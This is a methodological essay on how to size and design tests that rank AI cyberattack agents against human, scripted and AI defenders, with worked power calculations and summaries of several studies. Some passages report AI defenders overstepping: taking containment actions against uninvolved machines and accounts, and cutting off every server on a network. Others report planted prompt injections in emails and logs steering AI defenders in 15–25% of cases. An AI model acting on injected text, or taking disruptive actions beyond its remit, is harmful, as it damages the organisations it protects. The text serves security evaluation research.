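### When limits save defenders

In the earlier crossover example, the fit between defender and attacker (I) varied by 1.5 hours, chance (E) varied by 2 hours, and the true difference between the attackers was 2 hours. Suppose those figures describe free play and that limits cut I to 1 hour and E to 1.5 hours.

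| Rules | I² + E² | True difference | Defenders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free play | 6.25 | 2 hours | 25 |
| Limits that leave the difference alone | 3.25 | 2 hours | 13 |
| Limits that also shrink the difference | 3.25 | 1.2 hours | 36 |

The number of defenders is proportional to (I² + E²) / (true difference)². The limits break even at the difference *d* for which this ratio is the same as in free play:

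3.25 / d² = 6.25 / 2², so d = 2 × √(3.25 / 6.25) ≈ 1.44 hours.

These limits reduce the combined noise by 28%, from 2.5 hours to 1.8. The test needs fewer defenders only if the limits shrink the difference being measured by less than 28%.

A small spread in scores is no evidence that the limits are working. In Aref and colleagues' six-point game, the attacker could take at most one point per round. If all six points held equal amounts of data, even the worst defender would keep 83% of the data each round. A rule like this narrows the gap between good and bad scores without making attackers easier to tell apart.

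A defence can shrink the difference between attackers by far more than 28%. Nyberg and colleagues used two attackers, and the gap between them almost vanished once people defended the network. Nobody played that network without limits, so we can't tell how much of the gap would have remained in free play.

Limits on defenders also do not reduce variation in the attacker's own behavior. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 attacks on an unchanging target, 100 by each of four older models. All four typically achieved their first exploit after about 30 seconds, but their later choices varied. One model reused a password from one service on another 57% of the time, a second did so 49% of the time, and the other two never did. Overloaded servers at one provider also cut short 39 of the 100 runs by its model.

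If the attacker's own variation has a standard deviation of 1.8 hours, E can't fall below 1.8 hours, however tightly organisers restrict the defenders. With I at 1 hour, the comparison would then need 17 defenders instead of 13, and the limits would break even at a difference of about 1.65 hours. Before recruiting anyone, testers can estimate the attacker's variation by running the same attacker many times against a scripted defender.

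### What a pilot study can check

A small pilot with people can catch a serious failure. Suppose testers know that two practice attackers finish ten hours apart in free play, and eight defenders then face both under the limits. With the reduced noise in the example, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would be about two hours either side of the estimate. Testers would notice if the gap had fallen to three hours, but they could not distinguish a drop to eight hours, which would be acceptable, from a drop to seven, which is just past the break-even point.

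Confirming that the noise has fallen is much harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in I² + E² from 6.25 to 3.25, testers would need about 75 defenders under each set of rules, three times as many as the free-play comparison needs. This makes no sense for a single comparison that might need 12 fewer people, but an institute that uses the same range and limits for years could build up the evidence gradually from its ordinary runs.

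Testers should also decide beforehand the smallest difference that matters to them. Willis, Bayer and colleagues (2023), in *A Hybrid Approach to Combat Simulation Experimentation*, suggest this for military simulations, along with pilot runs to estimate the variance. If only a gap of eight hours or more would change anyone's decision, a few defenders could detect it even in free play, and limits would barely reduce the number of defenders needed. Limits would still help another institute repeat the test under the same conditions.

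### Whether people become slow scripts

A sceptic could argue that an analyst with a ten-minute deadline, two commands and a written standard of evidence has little left to decide, and so would do the same thing as a script, but more slowly and with more mistakes.

Organisers can test whether defenders adapt by showing them the same alert after two different histories, or by checking how well a fixed rule predicts their choices. But defenders could pass both tests by adapting in ways that make no difference to the attack. They might also adapt to the rules instead of the attacker. If every isolation takes effect after 15 minutes, for example, experienced players may start ordering isolations on a hunch and cancelling the ones they turn out not to need. Defenders in a real SOC without that delay would have no reason to do this.

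Organisers should therefore also compare each attacker's results against people with its results against the best available script, under the same limits. In the example with reduced noise, 13 people would be enough to detect a 2-hour gap between attackers, but so would nine scripted runs per attacker. If both kinds of defence always gave the same gap, the script would be the better choice. If one attacker did much worse against people than its results against the script suggested, the people's judgement would be adding information that the script didn't provide.

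With 13 people and nine scripted runs per attacker, testers would reliably detect a disagreement between the two gaps only if it were at least about 2.8 hours. Unlimited scripted runs would lower this threshold to 2 hours, and only more people could lower it further. So a finding that people and scripts agree will be weak unless the organisers have tested several pairs of attackers.

### How far a ranking carries

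A test under one set of limits supports a narrow claim, for example that attacker B beat attacker A against defenders who had certain tools and an hour's delay before containment. The ranking may reverse for an organisation that responds in ten minutes, as in the earlier example with a fast, noisy attacker and a slow, quiet one.

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from AI attackers facing AI defenders. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five government-linked hacking groups, and ran each version once against each of two defenders. One defender also used Opus 4.6, and the other used alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own hardware. The table shows how many machines each attacker took over on a simulated company network.

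| Group imitated | Against Opus 4.6 | Against alias2-mini |
|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 6 | 12 |
| APT29 | 3 | 6 |
| APT41 | 4 | 11 |
| APT44 | 2 | 10 |
| Lazarus | 8 | 10 |

The Lazarus version did best against one defender and the APT28 version against the other. The APT44 version came last against Opus 4.6 but tied for third against alias2-mini. Each pairing was run only once, so luck could explain all of these differences, and the experiment doesn't prove that the ranking depends on the defence. A ranking from a single defence also establishes little without repeated runs.

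The same five attackers also tried a military network, and every attempt ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. A score that recorded only wins and losses would have rated all five equally on both networks, since they always won on the other network and never won on this one. Organisers can use limits to avoid such extremes. They can shorten the delay before containment if a practice attacker always wins, or lengthen the delay if the attacker always loses. They should not adjust the limits using the attackers they plan to compare, because the limits they choose might happen to favour one of them.

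Testers can vary the limits to see whether a ranking of attackers still holds. Giving each of the four limits a strict and a loose setting and varying them together takes fewer defenders than changing one limit at a time, which would require a new set for each change. There are 16 possible combinations, but eight are enough to estimate each limit's separate effect if, for any two limits, every pair of settings occurs equally often. With 32 defenders, four people play under each of the eight combinations, one for each arrangement of attacker order and network. Each limit is then strict for 16 people and loose for the other 16.

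Testers then compare the gap between attackers under the two settings. Each gap comes from only half the defenders, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one gap from the other doubles the variance again. With 32 defenders and the noise of free play, testers would reliably detect only changes of about 3.5 hours or more, such as from a 2-hour lead for B under the strict setting to a 1.5-hour lead for A under the loose one. Detecting a change from a 2-hour gap to no gap would take about 98 defenders.

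An affordable study can rule out large reversals in the ranking but not small ones. Testers should report the gap under every setting and limit their claims to the range of settings they tried. A ranking that holds for delays of 10 and 60 minutes probably also holds for 30, but it is weak evidence about an organisation that takes two days.

### AI defenders on the same ranges

People are the most expensive part of the design. If attacker A takes 10 hours and attacker B takes 8, the 25 defenders in the free-play example spend 450 hours on scored runs alone. AI defenders can guard many copies of a range at once, and they don't get tired. If testers clear the AI defenders' memory after each run, nothing carries over to the next.

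In April 2026 Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues proposed adding such defenders to cyber ranges so that the ranges would stay difficult as attackers improved. Their attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed. It attacked each network first without opposition and then against an AI defender that could change firewall rules, stop programs, replace passwords, isolate machines and set up decoys. The attacker had to discover the network for itself, while the defender had administrator access. On the company and military networks, the defender also had a full description of the network and a 30-minute head start. *Synthetic APTs* later used the same two networks.

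On two simpler networks, the researchers tried three arrangements: one agent on a single machine, a separate agent on every machine, and one central agent that controlled them all. The table shows the results with Opus 4.6 as the defender, except where marked alias2-mini.

| Network | Defence | What the attacker captured |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | None | 6 of 6 flags |
| 6 machines | Agent on one machine | 4 of 6 flags |
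| 6 machines | Agents on every machine, or a central agent | No flags |
| 30 machines | None | 20 of 30 flags |
| 30 machines | Agent on one machine | 18 to 21 of 30 flags |
| 30 machines | Agents on every machine, or a central agent | No flags |
| Company | None | 11 of 13 machines in 4.2 hours |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 machines in 12.2 hours |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 machines in 4.8 hours |
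| Military | None | 16 machines in about 48 hours |
| Military | Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini | No machines |

The researchers summarise this as a fall in the attacker's success from 100% to between 0 and 55%. That summary covers only the more successful defences, leaving out the agents that guarded a single machine and alias2-mini's failure on the company network. The 100% figure also doesn't apply to the 30-machine network, where the undefended attacker captured two thirds of the flags.

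The 55% comes from the company network, where the attacker took 6 machines instead of 11. It still gained control of the whole domain, but needed about three times as long. An earlier undefended session on this network also ended with 6 machines taken, because some workstations crashed, so the drop from 11 to 6 may be partly due to luck.

The difference on the military network is also smaller than it looks. The undefended attacker took 16 machines, but needed about 48 hours over several sessions, whereas the defended sessions lasted about seven and five hours. One undefended session of about four hours had yielded three machines. Over similar periods, the attacker therefore took about three machines without a defender and none with one. The alias2-mini defender probably contributed little even to that difference, since it mistakenly put firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong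 part of the network. Existing protections such as strong passwords stopped the attack.

The agents that protected all 30 machines did so by blocking traffic until every server was unreachable, which no company could accept for long. A test that penalised lost services might have counted this as a failure. Such a rule more than halved the defenders' success rate in the earlier contests that Balassone and colleagues ran between AI teams.

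### Cheap runs and how much they vary

AI defenders are cheap. On the 30-machine network, a one-hour Opus 4.6 defence cost between $1.31 and $63. The cheapest and most expensive defences both kept the attacker from capturing any flags.

Testers would need many such sessions, because AI defenders vary too. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accept that single runs are not enough. In *Synthetic APTs*, the Opus 4.6 defender lost between two and eight machines on the company network, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. Part of that variation comes from differences in the attackers' instructions. If two attackers each varied this much and differed by two machines on average, testers would need about 23 runs of each to tell them apart, which would be routine with software but a long project with human defenders.

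*SIR-Bench* (2026) reports much steadier results for an AI agent that investigates alerts, with scores varying by only 1 to 3 percentage points over ten repeated evaluations. But each score averaged the agent's verdicts on 794 cases, whereas an entire attack on a range counts as only one case.

### Whether AI defenders act like people

More runs reduce the effect of chance, but they don't make an AI defender behave like a human one. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four AI models as responders to simulated incidents, with 40 incidents each and up to 15 steps per incident. All four identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against uninvolved machines, accounts or addresses in 45% to 82.5% of incidents. GPT-5.2 took a containment action in every incident, on average at about step 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 62.5% of incidents, on average between steps 10 and 11.

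An attacker that needs time would do far worse against GPT-5.2 than against Sonnet 4.5, so the choice of defending model could decide the ranking. These models are now old, and Barnes had no human group for comparison. But Nyberg and colleagues' experiment suggests that human defenders may be more restrained than at least some automated ones. Adding simulated office workers to the network in that experiment roughly doubled the automated defenders' penalties against the guided attacker, mainly because of false alarms, which the human defenders handled better.

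AI defenders also have weaknesses that people don't share. Barnes planted instructions in the emails and logs that the models had to read. The most effective ones, which imitated the surrounding material, influenced the models' actions in 15% to 25% of cases. An AI attacker that writes such instructions well could beat AI defenders but gain nothing from them against a human analyst, who might even notice the attack because of the planted instructions.

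On the company network, the Opus 4.6 defender changed every password except the default ones on the monitoring software. The attacker logged in to that software and found a new administrator password in its logs of the defender's commands. A human SOC could make the same mistake, but an analyst who saw the intruder using an hour-old password might work out that it had come from the logs. Testers would have to run the exercise with human defenders to learn how often analysts work this out.

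*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares 214 national security experts in a crisis wargame with AI-simulated teams playing the same game. The experts and the simulated teams broadly agreed, but differed significantly in individual actions. Telling the simulated players that they were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did. If newer models have the same weakness, testers could not produce a varied group of defenders by telling one copy of a model to be cautious and another to be bold.

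Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, tested eleven language models on four tasks. Simulating more people reduced the variance of the results but not their systematic bias, and reliability levelled off at around 50 to 100 simulated people. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) concludes that researchers must check simulated people against human data for each hypothesis and each model. These studies covered surveys and judgements, not network defence, but the statistical problem is the same. If B is 2 hours faster than A against people and 3 hours faster against AI defenders, a thousand runs against AI defenders will give a precise estimate that is still wrong by an hour for human defenders.

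Testers could check for such a bias by having several attackers face both people and AI defenders. If the gaps between, say, six attackers were similar against both kinds of defender, AI defenders would be a reasonable substitute for people in testing a seventh. Testers would need to repeat the check when they changed the defending model or when an attacker started using unfamiliar techniques. A defender that improves with every release keeps the range difficult but makes scores hard to compare from year to year, so testers should also keep an old version for comparison.

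Even without that check, AI defenders can help organisers plan a test with people. The AI defenders can play many times under each of the 16 combinations of limits, so that organisers can find the settings where the ranking seems to change and recruit people for those.

### Freezing what people did

The US Army's Maneuver Battle Lab, where Willis and some of his colleagues work, has another way of getting many repetitions from a few people. It uses computer simulations to test weapons and tactics for ground troops, and until 2019 soldiers directed every run. In a 2012 experiment on a new weapon sight, they completed 52 runs, or about 17 for each version. The opposing players learned to move more slowly so that the sight would find fewer of them. Staff also changed the simulation six times during the experiment, and the analysts then struggled to work out what had caused the results.

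The lab now asks soldiers to play several times and improve as much as they can. Trained operators record both sides' moves and turn them into a script. The soldiers watch a replay and correct the script until it matches what they intended. After that, nobody can change the tactics. The computer then runs the script at least 30 times for each version of the equipment.

In the first such experiment, in July 2020, the lab compared an existing mortar, an automated one, and an automated one with a precision round. People played each version eight times, and the computer repeated each 30 times from a script. The precision round's advantage in range over the automated mortar alone was statistically significant in the scripted runs but not in the human ones. Willis and colleagues write that the lab might have drawn the wrong conclusion without the scripted runs.

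That is possible, but the two sets of runs measure different things. Increasing the number of runs from 8 to 30 nearly halves the standard error, and a script also removes the variation in human decisions. The scripted runs show that the precision round reaches further when both sides repeat the same plan, but not how much of that advantage would remain once an enemy noticed it and changed tactics, as the opposing players did in 2012.

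A test of AI attackers would lose even more by freezing the defenders' tactics. The lab scripts both sides, so each side's plan still fits the other's. Testers can't script an AI attacker, because its choices are what they want to measure. An instruction to isolate the file server at minute 40 is useless if the attacker has gone somewhere else. The script would need general rules drawn from what experienced human defenders did, such as isolating any server that sends data to an unfamiliar address. A defender following these rules would probably beat one that a tester had invented, but unlike the human defenders, it couldn't infer anything about the attacker it faced.

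Repeating one team's script also preserves that team's peculiarities. In the free-play example, unlimited repetition would remove the chance variation E but not the effect of the fit between that team and each attacker. The estimated gap between attackers would still have a standard deviation of about 2.1 hours, slightly more than the true difference. Testers would therefore need scripts from several teams. If the scripts behaved like the teams they came from, 12 scripts, each run five times against each attacker, would be about as informative as 25 live defenders.

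The lab values scripts partly because it can reuse them. After a 2020 experiment compared current rifles with two new ones, the sponsor asked about a third new rifle, and the lab got an answer by putting it into the existing script instead of running another full experiment. But the soldiers had never had the chance to work out how best to use that rifle or fight against it. Frozen cyber defenders could likewise face a new AI attacker on the day of its release, but they would use tactics that people had developed against older attackers. If the new attacker won easily, testers would need live defenders to find out whether people could have learned to stop it.
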